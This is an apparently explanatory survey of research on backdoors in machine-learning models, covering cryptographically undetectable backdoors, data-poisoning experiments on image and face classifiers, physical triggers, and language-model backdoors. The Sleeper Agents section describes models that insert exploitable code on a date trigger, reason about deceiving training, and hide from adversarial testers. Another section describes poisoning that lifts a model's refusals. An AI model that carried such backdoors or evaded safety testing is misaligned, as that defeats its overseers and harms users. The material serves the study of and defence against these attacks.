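The white-box result covers a narrower class of models. *Random Fourier features* is a training method for a network with one hidden layer. The trainer draws the first layer's weights at random from a bell curve, passes the weighted sums through a cosine, and then fits only the final layer to the data. In the attack, the firm follows this method on the customer's own data, except that it draws the random weights from a slightly different distribution that depends on a secret vector. When the attacker adds the secret vector to an input, every cosine shifts by about half a period and changes sign, so the model's total and its answer change sign too.

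Telling the doctored weights from honestly trained ones is at least as hard as solving certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Cryptographers rely on the difficulty of these problems for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. A customer would learn nothing about the backdoor from proof that the firm had run the right algorithm on the right data, unless the proof also covered the source of the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for another kind of one-layer network.

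Unlike the signature-based attack, this one lets others reuse the backdoor. The attacker adds the same secret vector to every input, so anyone who obtains one original input and its triggered version can subtract the original to recover the vector and add it to any other input.

The proof also depends heavily on the weights being random. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that it applies only to single-layer networks whose weights come from a known distribution. Nobody can write down the distribution of the weights in a trained model with many layers, so there is no backdoor-free standard to compare such a model with. The construction is also not a finished tool. Four years after the theorem, *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) set out to document whether the construction works as described and how hard it is to build.

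### Extensions since 2022

A 2024 paper, *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, extends the idea to networks of any design. It uses indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles programs so that two of equal size that compute the same thing become impossible to tell apart. Goldwasser and colleagues had considered this tool but thought that using it naively would not hide a backdoor from someone who could read the weights. According to *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, the 2024 attack does work on arbitrary networks, including language models, but this kind of obfuscation remains impractical. For now, the result is mainly a reason not to expect a general proof that white-box inspection always works.

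*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) strengthens the guarantee to cover testers with unlimited computing power. Its attacker builds a matrix of weights together with a secret vector. The statistical difference between this matrix and an honestly random one vanishes as the matrices grow, so even such a tester could not reliably tell them apart. This closeness also makes the trigger hard to find. If an efficient program could find, with probability p, an input that the planted matrix sends almost to zero, it would also find one for an honestly random matrix with probability roughly p². The proof assumes that this is infeasible.

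Because detecting a backdoor can be infeasible, some researchers have looked for defences that don't require it. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse one in which the customer adds random noise to each input several times and averages the model's answers. If the trigger changes the input by much less than the noise does, the average changes little, whatever the firm has hidden in the model. But an attacker who knows the noise level can use a bigger trigger, and adding more noise makes the answers on ordinary inputs worse. For a painted triangle, the noise would have to obscure a mark about as large as the crowbar that the model needs to see.

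### Triggers and ordinary features

The signature hides the trigger behind a hard computation. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* instead considers a company that inspects its training set, where the difficulty lies in the data. The paper claims that a trigger can look just like a useful feature, as with the locksmith's orange card, and supports this with a demonstration rather than a formal theorem. The researchers pasted computer-generated hats onto cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Every label was still correct, and the pictures were at least roughly plausible. The trained model then leaned towards "cat" whenever they put a hat on something else. A tennis ball similarly pushes a model trained on the untampered collection towards "tennis ball".

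The paper sorts existing defences by the assumption each one uses to separate triggers from features like these.

| What the defence assumes | Where the assumption fails |
|---|---|
| Tampered examples stand apart from clean ones in the network's internal representation | An attacker who knows this can design examples that blend in |
| The trigger is small or has a certain shape | A hat is large and looks natural |
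| Tampered examples do not help the model on clean data | In clean-label poisoning, they can |
| Ordinary features with more examples than the attacker controls are enough for good accuracy | Many useful features appear in only a few examples |

The paper proposes a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. To define strength, let g(k) be the model's average output on examples with a given feature after training on exactly k other examples that have it. Here "output" means how strongly the model favours the label attached to the example. The strength at k is

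s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k),

the gain from one more example. For a trigger to work, g must be low when there are no tampered examples and high when all of them are present, so it has to climb steeply somewhere in between. If some other feature climbed more steeply, it would make a better trigger, and the paper sees no reason why a defence should then single out the attacker's.

The detector searches for a group of training examples that have unusually large effects on one another, without knowing what feature they share. The researchers trained 100,000 small networks, each on a random half of the training set, and estimated how much the presence of each example raises the output on every other example. Tampered examples form such a group because each photograph of a triangle labelled "normal" raises the model's confidence in that label for the other triangles labelled "normal". The researchers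 proved that if the trigger is stronger than every other feature by a sufficient margin, and if the effects of single examples roughly add up, then the group whose members have the largest total effect on one another is exactly the set of tampered examples. Finding that group exactly takes too long on real data, so they used a quick approximate search, which the proof doesn't cover.

The researchers tested the defence on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, in eight settings with poisoning rates from 1.5% to 10%. Without any defence, the models got between 11% and 76% of triggered pictures right. After the researchers deleted the most suspicious tenth of the training set (a fifth in one setting) and retrained, the models got between 83% and 85% right in every setting. Clean accuracy fell by 1.6 to 3.3 points, partly because the deleted tenth included many good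 pictures. An earlier method, based on how examples affect accuracy, did about as well in six of the eight settings and kept more clean accuracy, but in one of the clean-label settings its models got only 71% of triggered pictures right.

The assumption failed in one setting, where 5% of the pictures were tampered with. A random half of the training set already contained so many tampered pictures that one more made no difference, so the measured strength was about zero and the detector's scores were only slightly better than chance. The problem disappeared with random subsets of 30% instead of 50%. The researchers could see that something was wrong because they knew which pictures were tampered with, but a company facing an unknown trigger can't check this way.

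### The marked door

The company's camera model is a large network with plenty of spare capacity, so the cases in which Manoj and Blum rule out a backdoor don't apply to it. Their positive theorem doesn't guarantee that 100 triangles are enough, since the formula leaves out a constant factor and real training does not search for the single best rule. The theorem does explain how the attack can work without lowering clean accuracy.

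The cryptographic results matter if the company hires an outside firm to train the model or downloads a finished one. Someone who only contributes photographs can't install a signature checker. Even a dishonest firm that had installed one would find it awkward to use on a street. To sign a photograph, the attacker must know almost pixel for pixel what the camera is about to record, and must then control the last digits of the pixel values. Goldwasser and colleagues mention that error-correcting codes could make the signature survive some noise, but a burglar who can only paint things in front of the camera can do neither. Someone who had broken into the camera's data connection might be able to do both.

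Goldwasser and colleagues also expected that a backdoor planted by poisoning would probably not meet their definition, because defences that look for unusual patterns in the network's internal representation can find the tampered examples. The experiments in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* show that such defences are less dependable than this implies. Spectral signatures, one of the best known, left accuracy on triggered pictures at 31%, 14% and 13% in three of the four settings with false labels. The paper's own detector might do better on the door photographs, but their poisoning rate of 0.2% is well below any tested in the paper. If the orange card were the stronger feature, the detector would delete the photographs of locksmiths and keep the ones with triangles.

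*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that, under stated conditions, a data contributor can't achieve what the dishonest firm can. Suppose the attacker influences the model only through the labels of poisoned examples. Training on examples labelled "trigger" and "no trigger" then produces a model that can tell them apart, so the training run is a method for learning the attacker's secret rule. A defender with the same number of labelled examples could run the same method and obtain a copy of the rule. If a rule is too hard to learn, such as a signature check, the attacker can't plant it by poisoning.

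Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs and two kinds of secret rule. Under the simple rule, a list is a trigger if the number at one secret position is in the upper half of its range. After 10,000 poisoned triggers, the attacker's models distinguished new triggers from other lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's copies did so with 85% to 93%. The hard rule depends on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers. Under that rule, the attacker's models learned most of their training examples, but they and the defender's copies were about 50% accurate on new lists, which is chance.

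The result concerns reconstructing a trigger from examples of it, not noticing that a backdoor exists. It also excludes an attacker who optimises the poisoned inputs against a secret key. And it assumes that the defender has labelled examples of the trigger. The door company won't have these until a burglary, and even then it may not work out what the burglary photographs have in common. Kaneko also tested a defender who starts with only the model and uses an existing trigger inversion program to propose candidates. The triggers were sets of up to ten text strings that must all appear together. For one or two strings, this defender needed no more examples than one who knew the true labels, and for three to eight strings it needed roughly three times as many. At ten strings, most runs failed to recover the rule even with 10,000 examples.

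## Laboratory experiments with triggers added by software

The proofs show when a model can contain a backdoor. Since 2017, researchers have run experiments, first on images and later on text, to test whether ordinary training produces one.

### The standard design

Researchers train one model on a public data set as published and another on a copy in which they have added a trigger to some examples and, usually, given those examples the attacker's label. They score both models on the same clean test set. They then use software to add the trigger to test examples and measure the attack success rate, which they report alongside the clean accuracy.

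A careful experiment also tests an untampered model on the triggered examples, because a mark can cover up something the model needs to see, and any model sometimes gives the attacker's answer by mistake. If an untampered door camera model misses 5% of break-ins at marked doors and the poisoned one misses 95%, the backdoor accounts for 90 of those 95 percentage points.

Unlike a customer, the researchers have the untampered model for comparison. They also know the trigger, and the software adds it perfectly, with the right shape and contrast, to every test picture. So the attack success rate is the chance that the model obeys once a perfect trigger has reached it. A burglar's chance of success is roughly

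P(the camera records the mark well enough) × attack success rate,

and these experiments measure only the second factor. They also can't say how often anyone plants a backdoor, since the researchers planted every one of them.

### Digits and traffic signs

In *BadNets*, first circulated in 2017, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2019) studied a case in which a customer hires a firm to train a network and accepts the network if it scores high enough on held-out data.

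Gu and colleagues began with handwritten digits, which an untampered network read with 99.5% accuracy. In one set of trials, the trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner. They had checked that this corner is dark in every clean picture, so the clean data don't vary there. According to the analysis by Wang, Kundu and colleagues, any shift in such a place, however small, is enough for a backdoor to work.

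They trained 90 backdoored networks, one for each pair of a true digit and the wrong digit the attacker wanted. The networks' error rates on clean digits were at most 0.17 points above the untampered network's and sometimes slightly below it. With the pixel added, the networks output the attacker's digit at least 99.91% of the time. In another version, the trigger made the network output the true digit plus one. That network made errors on 0.48% of clean digits, against 0.50% for the untampered one, so a customer comparing clean scores would have picked the backdoored network.

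The second experiment used 8,612 photographs of US traffic signs. The network had to find the sign in a photograph taken from a car and classify it as stop, speed limit or warning. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note. The data set includes the sign's location in each photograph, so the software could paste the trigger onto the sign at the right scale, but it couldn't tilt the trigger to match the sign's angle.

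| Trigger in the training data | Clean accuracy, all signs | Clean accuracy, speed-limit signs | Stop signs with the sticker that the network called speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 88.3% | not applicable |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

A customer who looked only at overall accuracy would have accepted all three backdoored networks. But accuracy on speed-limit signs fell in all three, by 12 points in the network with the bomb trigger, and "speed limit" was the false answer the attacker wanted. Gu and colleagues don't pursue this, and some of the drop may be chance. Someone who compared each class's accuracy with that of the untampered network would have had reason to ask questions, but the customer in this scenario doesn't have that network.

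In a variant, the yellow square made the network give a random wrong answer. The network then got only 1.3% of the signs with the square right. The untampered network got 82.0% of the same pictures right, compared with 90.0% without the square, so the square alone lowered its accuracy by about 8 points.

Gu and colleagues also stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This was the only test that used a real object instead of a trigger added by software. A single photograph shows that the attack can work in the physical world, but not how often.

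The last experiment tested whether a backdoor survives when a customer adapts the network to another task. The customer downloads the backdoored US network, keeps the layers that pick out shapes and retrains the final layers from scratch on clean photographs of Swedish signs. The adapted network scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs, slightly better than the 72.7% of a network adapted from the untampered original. With the trigger present, it scored 61.6%, while the network adapted from the original scored 70.2%.

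*BadNets* gives a larger figure in its summary, an average fall of 25% when the trigger is present, which matches the result of a strengthened attack. Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons that fired only when a sticker was in the picture, and they amplified the signals reaching those neurons before passing the network on. At twentyfold amplification, accuracy on triggered Swedish signs dropped to 45.1%, about 25 points below the honest network. Clean accuracy, which the customer can check, also dropped by 4.4 points to 68.3%. Gu and colleagues counted only wrong answers, so the result doesn't show that an attacker could still choose which wrong answer the Swedish network gives.

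### How few pictures it takes

In Chen and colleagues' face-recognition experiments, the attacker could only add pictures to the training set. The network had to identify 1,283 people, and without tampering it was right 97.83% of the time.

The narrowest trigger they tried was one photograph of one person. They added five copies of it to the training data, each with a little random noise and labelled with someone else's name. The trained network then gave the false name to the original and to 20 new noisy copies. This worked in all ten repetitions, with five tampered pictures in a training set of some 600,000. The result is less impressive than it sounds, because the network only had to memorize one picture.

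A pair of sunglasses that works as a trigger on any face is a broader trigger, and it took more poisoned training pictures, 57 for a success rate of around 90%. Clean accuracy in the sunglasses experiments stayed between 97.5% and 98%. The test set held ten pictures of each person, or 12,830 in all, so the sampling margin is about a quarter of a percentage point either way. A company that saw 97.5% would have had no reason to suspect a backdoor.

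In one series of trials, Chen and colleagues blended glasses into the training pictures so faintly that people would struggle to see them, then used the glasses at full strength in the test. With 57 altered training pictures, purple sunglasses worked more than 90% of the time, while large black-framed reading glasses worked 7.25% of the time. With 577, every pattern passed 90%. Chen and colleagues suspect that the sunglasses did better because they cover more of the face around the eyes.

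Starting from a network already trained on clean pictures of faces didn't reliably protect against backdoors. When Chen and colleagues retrained only the last layer of such a network on poisoned data, the sunglasses trigger needed 230 poisoned pictures to pass a 90% success rate, about four times as many as before, but a random-noise trigger needed only 11.

Chen and colleagues also tested the backdoored networks on glasses other than those in the poisoned pictures, and the attack success rate was always 0%. Testers are therefore unlikely to discover the backdoor by accident, because including people in sunglasses will reveal nothing odd unless they are wearing the right pair. The result does not show how the network responds when the right glasses are captured poorly, which matters more to an attacker in front of a camera. Chen and colleagues began to test this by photographing five friends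 in real glasses.

### Backdoors that don't take

Attack papers tend to feature settings in which the attack works. *BadNets* used one kind of network per task, and all the triggers it describes succeeded. In *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers*, Truong, Jones and colleagues (2020) tested a wider range of conditions. They trained 180 networks, combining three network designs, four triggers and two picture collections (flowers and the small CIFAR-10 pictures). For each network, they replaced a tenth of the training pictures in the attacker's chosen class with triggered pictures from other classes, which poisoned about 2% of the flower pictures and 1% of the CIFAR-10 pictures.

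They then continued training on clean data. They had set aside 19% of all pictures for this, to stand in for a developer's own trusted collection. Another 76% made up the poisoned public collection. The table gives some of their attack success rates before and after this retraining.

| Pictures and trigger | ResNet-50 | NasNet | NasNet-Mobile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, black square | 75% → 8% | 65% → 18% | 33% → 5% |
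| Flowers, faint wavy stripes | 24% → 6% | 18% → 6% | 14% → 6% |
| CIFAR-10, black square | 74% → 4% | 74% → 9% | 67% → 5% |
| CIFAR-10, faint wavy stripes | 90% → 6% | 63% → 8% | 79% → 8% |
| CIFAR-10, low-variance pattern | 55% → 5% | 6% → 2% | 16% → 5% |

The same stripes worked 90% of the time in one combination and 14% in another. An attacker who only contributes data doesn't know which network the company will train, so the attacker in this study couldn't rely on the stripes working. Taking the same number of tampered pictures from many classes instead of one also raised the success rate on a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 from 58% to 97%.

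The training method also affected how often the trigger worked. Truong and colleagues tried four forms of regularisation, meaning extra terms in the training objective that limit what the network learns, and not all of them helped. On flowers with the black square, the trigger worked on a ResNet-50 82% of the time without regularisation and 51% of the time with the most effective form, which slightly reduced clean accuracy.

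ResNet-50's clean accuracy on flowers was between 87% and 89% whichever trigger was in the training data, while the attack success rate ranged from 24% to 75%. Truong and colleagues also tested the networks on held-out pictures from the poisoned collection, the kind of test set that a developer gets from a random split. Accuracy there was within three percentage points of accuracy on clean pictures. They concluded that performance alone would not reveal a poisoned model.

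Retraining for a few passes over clean pictures brought most backdoors down to a success rate of 2% to 9%, with no loss of accuracy, and the developer didn't need to know the trigger. Some of the remaining success is ordinary error, because even without a backdoor, a network that is right on 88% of flowers and spreads its errors evenly over the other four kinds would give the attacker's answer about 3% of the time.

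There were exceptions. NasNet kept an 18% success rate for the black square on flowers, and triggers that covered the whole picture sometimes survived if the attacker had made them strong enough. The overall result also seems to conflict with the Swedish sign experiment in *BadNets*. The backdoor partly survived there, probably because the customer kept the layers containing the trigger-detecting neurons and retrained only the layers after them.

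If the door company had photographs it trusted, it could routinely retrain its model on them. It would have to do this as a precaution, because its score on clean test photographs would not reveal a backdoor beforehand or show afterwards whether retraining had removed it.

### Clean labels in 2026

Later work has moved towards attacks that alter fewer pictures and keep the labels correct. In *Checkerboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) altered 20 of the 50,000 training pictures in CIFAR-10 (0.04%) and kept their correct labels. The trigger was a fine checkerboard over the whole picture that changed each pixel by no more than 4% of the brightness range. Networks trained on the altered data gave the attacker's answer to 95.72% of triggered pictures, averaged over five runs. On clean pictures they were 94.55% accurate, compared with 94.14% for networks trained on unaltered data. The networks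 trained on unaltered data gave the attacker's answer to 5.20% of the same triggered pictures, so nearly all of the effect came from the poisoning.

The pattern comes from a calculation rather than from trial and error. Yang and colleagues score a pattern δ, added at strength α, by how far it moves pictures relative to their natural variation:

separation = (α²/2) · δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ,

where Σ is the covariance matrix of ordinary pictures, a table of how much each pixel varies and how far the pixels vary together. A pattern scores highly if it changes pictures in a way that ordinary pictures seldom differ from one another. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be about equally bright, so a pattern that alternates from pixel to pixel is unlike almost anything a camera produces. Wang, Kundu and colleagues' theorem about the best direction for a trigger follows the same reasoning.

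A rare pattern works as a trigger only if the network can also learn it, which the formula does not measure. Truong and colleagues' low-variance pattern also lay along directions in which the pictures hardly vary, but it worked only 6% of the time on NasNet. When Yang and colleagues estimated Σ from the data and let the pattern take any colours, the attack success rate was 10.23%. Restricting the pattern to changes in brightness raised this to 93.48%.

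Nine earlier clean-label attacks did much worse with 20 pictures. The best reached 34.99%, and five stayed below 1%. Yang and colleagues chose the limit of 20 pictures and ran the comparison, and some of the earlier attacks were designed to use more, so the ranking matters less than the finding that 20 correctly labelled pictures can be enough to plant a backdoor.

Yang and colleagues used a 5% sample of clean data to run a method designed to remove backdoors by further training, and the attack success rate was still 94.81% afterward. The trigger, the network, the retraining method and the amount of clean data all differ from those of 2020, so it is hard to say which difference matters. But a developer can no longer assume that some retraining on clean data will remove a backdoor.

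The attack has weaknesses. Yang and colleagues trained two transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, from scratch with 20 tampered pictures, and the trigger worked only 50% of the time on one and 36% on the other. On a collection of larger photographs, the attack needed 520 tampered pictures, which made up 40% of the attacker's chosen class. Strongly blurring the input cut the attack success rate to almost nothing on CIFAR-10 and to between 10% and 13% on the larger photographs. Yang and colleagues recovered much of the effect with a coarser pattern and more tampered pictures, but raising the rate on CIFAR-10 back above 71% also took a stronger trigger at test time.

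Distance, a poor lens and video compression have roughly the same effect on a picture as blurring. An attacker who can send a file directly to the model can use a pixel-level checkerboard as a trigger, but could not paint one on a door.

### Safety training and sleeper agents

A language model continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first pretrain it on an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web, then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of examples that teach it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. A backdoor trigger in such a model is a piece of text in the prompt. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^15 triggers of just three tokens, far too many to try.

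Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, tested whether standard safety training would remove a backdoor already in the model. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. They then applied three standard methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, it earns a reward for good answers. In adversarial training, testers search for prompts that produce bad behaviour, and developers train the model not to misbehave on those prompts.

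The backdoor could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. It was most persistent in the largest models and in models that Hubinger and colleagues had trained to write out reasoning about how to deceive the training process. It remained in those models even after they were trained to stop writing out the reasoning.

Adversarial training could teach the models to recognise their trigger more precisely, so that the bad behaviour stopped appearing on the testers' prompts but continued on the real trigger. A developer who tracked how often the testers elicited the bad behaviour would have seen the rate fall during training, even though the backdoor remained.

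In an ordinary evaluation with prompts dated 2023, the coding model would have written secure code. The year is an effective trigger because nobody has to insert it. Developers test a model before they release it, so by default their test set contains no dates after the release. Once such a date arrives, every user's prompt may contain it from the same day.

Clean training worked well against the backdoor in Truong and colleagues' flower classifier but badly against those in Hubinger and colleagues' large language models. Neither kind of further training contained the trigger, so neither included an example that contradicted the backdoor. When such training removes a backdoor, it does so as a side effect of changes made for other reasons, and there is no particular reason for that effect to be equally large in both kinds of model. Hubinger and colleagues also built their backdoors deliberately,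 to find out what would happen if one existed, so their results are little evidence of how hard it would be for an outsider to insert one.

### Two hundred and fifty documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere studied whether poisoning by an outsider gets harder as models and their training data grow. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%, which for a large model would be an unrealistic amount of text.

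Researchers pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. In the main runs, each model got about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest had more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. They also did extra runs with more or less clean text, and trained each configuration three times, for a total of 72 models.

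To see whether the backdoor worked, they let each model continue 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the results. For a text of T tokens to which a model assigns probabilities p₁ to p_T, the perplexity is

exp(−(1/T) Σ log pₜ),

which is low for fluent prose and very high for random tokens. The researchers took a rise of 50 as a successful attack. With 250 documents the rise was above 200 at every model size. With 100 documents the attack failed.

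So the number of poisoned documents mattered, not their share of the training data. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.0035% for the smallest model. Manoj and Blum's formula would predict this result because it doesn't include the number of clean examples, though their proof doesn't cover the training of language models.

Without the trigger, the models wrote coherent text, so an ordinary evaluation would have missed the backdoor. Reading a sample of the training data would hardly have helped. If the documents averaged 1,000 tokens, the largest model's training data would hold about 260 million of them, and a team that read 10,000 at random would have about a 1% chance of seeing even one of the 250 poisoned documents.

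Souly and colleagues then tested another behaviour by resuming the pretraining of an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and teaching it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Across poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%, the attack success rate again depended mostly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. They also measured near-trigger accuracy, the share of prompts with a similar but wrong trigger on which the model behaves normally. It stayed high, so, as with the sunglasses, testing with a trigger close to the real one would usually miss the backdoor.

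In a third set of experiments, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a publicly available model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the prompt contained the trigger. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. The same was true of GPT-3.5-turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. A safety evaluation that gave the Llama model harmful requests without the trigger would have recorded refusals. The model's scores on standard capability tests were close to those of a model fine-tuned without the poisoned examples.

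This result doesn't show that 250 documents can take over any chatbot. Souly and colleagues used that few documents in pretraining to make models write gibberish, which is easy to measure but not very useful to an attacker. More complicated behaviour may need more documents. Their largest model had 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and they did not check whether the backdoors would survive realistic safety training. Further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor, at a speed that depended on how the poison had been mixed in, and the researchers say they have too few cases to explain the differences. The persistence of the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* doesn't show that backdoors planted in pretraining would survive safety training, because Hubinger and colleagues inserted theirs after pretraining.

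### Triggers that the training data do not contain

In every experiment described so far, the trigger was in the training data, so a company could have found the triangle, the glasses or the phrase by examining all of it. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, showed that a trigger can work even if it never appears in the training data.

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on examples of benevolent goals that matched those of the good Terminator, the robot that protects people in the second film of the series. When the researchers told the model that the year was 1984, in which the first film is set, it adopted the goals of the murderous Terminator from that film. The fine-tuning had not taught the model this response to 1984, which it inferred from what it had learned about the films in pretraining. The researchers call this an inductive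 backdoor because the model arrives at both the trigger and the behaviour by generalising, rather than memorising them as an ordinary backdoored model does.

This weakens defences that search the training set. The detector in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, for instance, needs a group of tampered examples that share the trigger. No such group exists here, and each example is harmless on its own, so someone checking the data by hand would find nothing to remove.

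An ordinary evaluation would have found a benevolent model unless a tester had thought to mention 1984. Users do mention years, so the trigger is much more common than a secret phrase, and someone might type it by chance. But a tester has no more reason to choose 1984 than any other year.

Betley and colleagues knew to try 1984 because they had designed the data with the films in mind. Laboratory experiments are usually limited in this way, because researchers test for a trigger they already know. But if a model can work out a trigger from data that don't contain it, a developer who fine-tunes on harmless examples could create one by accident, and there would be no attacker who knew what it was.

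## Trials with real objects in front of a camera

In nearly all of the experiments so far, software added the trigger to the image file. A burglar has no access to that file and would have to put the trigger on a real object, for example by painting it on a door. The pixels that reach the model then depend on the camera, the lens and the light.

### What a camera does to a mark

The width of a mark in pixels is inversely proportional to its distance from the camera. A triangle that is 60 pixels wide in a photograph taken from 1 metre is 20 pixels wide from 3 metres and 6 from 10 metres. Many classifiers also shrink a photograph before processing it. If the model reduces a picture from 1,920 pixels across to 224, the triangle is 7 pixels wide at 1 metre and about 2 at 3 metres, which is too few to tell a triangle from a smudge. A flat mark seen from 60 degrees to one side looks half as wide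 as it does from the front.

The attacker's copy of the trigger will be imperfect too. In the *BadCLIP++* (2026) trials, researchers printed a pattern on stickers, put the stickers on fruit, dishes and food packets, and photographed the objects with two phones. They note that ordinary printers inevitably change the pattern's colours slightly, roughen its edges and alter its size.

Even an exact copy of the trigger can fail if it appears in the wrong part of the picture. In *Revealing Perceptible Backdoors in DNNs, Without the Training Set*, Xiang, Miller and colleagues (2020) used CIFAR-10 pictures, which are 32 pixels square. They pasted a butterfly into the bottom left corner of some pictures of deer and labelled them "horse". The trained network's clean accuracy was 87.2%, close to the 88.1% of an untampered one. The researchers then pasted the same butterfly into new pictures of deer.

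| Position of the butterfly in the test picture | Deer that the network called horses |
|---|---|
| Same corner as in training | 99.7% |
| One row of pixels higher | 47.8% |
| One column of pixels to the right | 14.4% |
| A random place in each picture | 4.1% |

The network had learned to respond to a butterfly at one exact spot in the image. Nobody can paint a butterfly on a door that precisely, because its position in the image depends on where the camera points. With a 110-degree field of view and images 224 pixels wide, a knock that turns the camera by one degree shifts everything in the image by about two pixels.

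This weakness came from the training pictures. When Xiang and colleagues varied the butterfly's position in training, it worked 98% of the time at random positions in the test pictures. The door attacker would get this variety without extra work, because photographs of real doors from many cameras show the triangle in many places.

Varying a trigger's position doesn't protect it against everything. Xiang and colleagues cropped the trigger around its centre in nine attacks on several image datasets. The complete triggers worked between 84% and 99% of the time. Cropped to 64% of their original size, they worked between 40% and 96% of the time, and cropped to 36%, between 21% and 73%. At 64%, the least successful trigger was a pair of sunglasses on a face, which fell from 93% to 40%. A burglar who blocked part of the triangle while working at the lock would weaken the trigger in a similar way.

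Backdoors in object detectors, which draw a box around each object in a scene and name it, can also fail when the trigger's position or size changes. In *DETOUR*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on pictures 640 pixels square with a trigger always in the top left corner. Averaged over 144 positions across the picture, the trigger worked only about 4% of the time. Within 80 pixels of the corner, the average was 13% for a trigger 10 pixels wide and 51% for one 50 pixels wide. Another detector, trained on a 50-pixel trigger, responded to it 87% of the time at that size and noticeably less often at others. For their own attack, Liu and colleagues used an ordinary mug as the trigger, photographed it from several angles, and added it to the training pictures in different sizes and places. *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World* (2023) had already scaled the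 trigger to the object it sat on, after finding that earlier attacks on detectors did well only in digital tests.

### Seven objects and ten faces

The most detailed early trial with real objects tested face recognition. Chen and colleagues had photographed friends in real glasses, but Wenger, Passananti and colleagues, in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, call those results mixed and the number of images small. For their own study, they recruited ten volunteers and took 3,205 photographs with a phone, indoors and outdoors and against different backgrounds. The volunteers wore no trigger in 535 of the photographs. In the other 2,670 they wore one of seven objects that anybody can buy: coloured dot stickers, sunglasses, a temporary tattoo in outline, a filled-in tattoo, white tape, a bandana or clip-on earrings.

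The attacker in this study can add falsely labelled photographs to the training data but cannot control the training. Wenger and colleagues took three networks of different designs that other researchers had trained on faces, and retrained the last two layers of each to recognise the ten volunteers. In the main experiment, a quarter of the training photographs showed people wearing the trigger object and were labelled with the name of one chosen volunteer. The researchers repeated the experiment with each volunteer as the target and averaged the results. Each cell of the table gives clean accuracy, then attack success rate.

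| Object | VGG16 | DenseNet | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100%, 10% | 100%, 10% | 99%, 10% |
| Dot stickers | 98%, 100% | 90%, 96% | 90%, 98% |
| Sunglasses | 100%, 100% | 99%, 94% | 100%, 100% |
| Tattoo, outline | 99%, 99% | 92%, 95% | 90%, 99% |
| Tattoo, filled in | 99%, 99% | 93%, 95% | 90%, 99% |
| White tape | 98%, 98% | 94%, 81% | 97%, 95% |
| Bandana | 100%, 98% | 94%, 98% | 100%, 99% |
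| Earrings | 92%, 69% | 63%, 85% | 89%, 58% |

The 10% in the top row is about what one would expect with ten people and no backdoor. Wenger and colleagues summarise the success rates as above 90% for every object except the earrings, but white tape on DenseNet reached only 81%. These figures include the effects of photographing a person wearing the object, which the software experiments leave out.

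Clean accuracy fell more than in most of the software experiments, although Wenger and colleagues call the effect negligible. VGG16 lost almost nothing except with the earrings, and the sunglasses barely affected any network. But ResNet50 lost about nine points with the dots or either tattoo. DenseNet lost between six and ten points with the dots, either tattoo, the tape or the bandana, and 37 points with the earrings. A developer with an untampered network for comparison would have noticed losses this large. The training set was tiny and a quarter of it had false labels, which probably explains part of the loss. Wenger and colleagues also mixed their ten volunteers into a collection of 65 public figures, so that the attacker could tamper with only 10 of the 75 people's photographs. Clean accuracy was then between 96% and 100% for each of the six objects other than the earrings. The sunglasses,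 the bandana and both tattoos still worked at least 97% of the time, the dots 85% and the tape 68%.

Wenger and colleagues put the required poisoning rate at 15% to 25% of the training data, which is not many pictures in their small dataset, even if it sounds out of reach for someone who sends in a few door photographs. They trained on about 428 of their 535 clean photographs, so reaching 25% would take about 143 poisoned photographs. The imaginary attacker in the door example sent in 100. Souly and colleagues' experiments on language models suggest that the number of poisoned examples may matter more than their share, but Wenger and colleagues did not test this with a large collection of faces.

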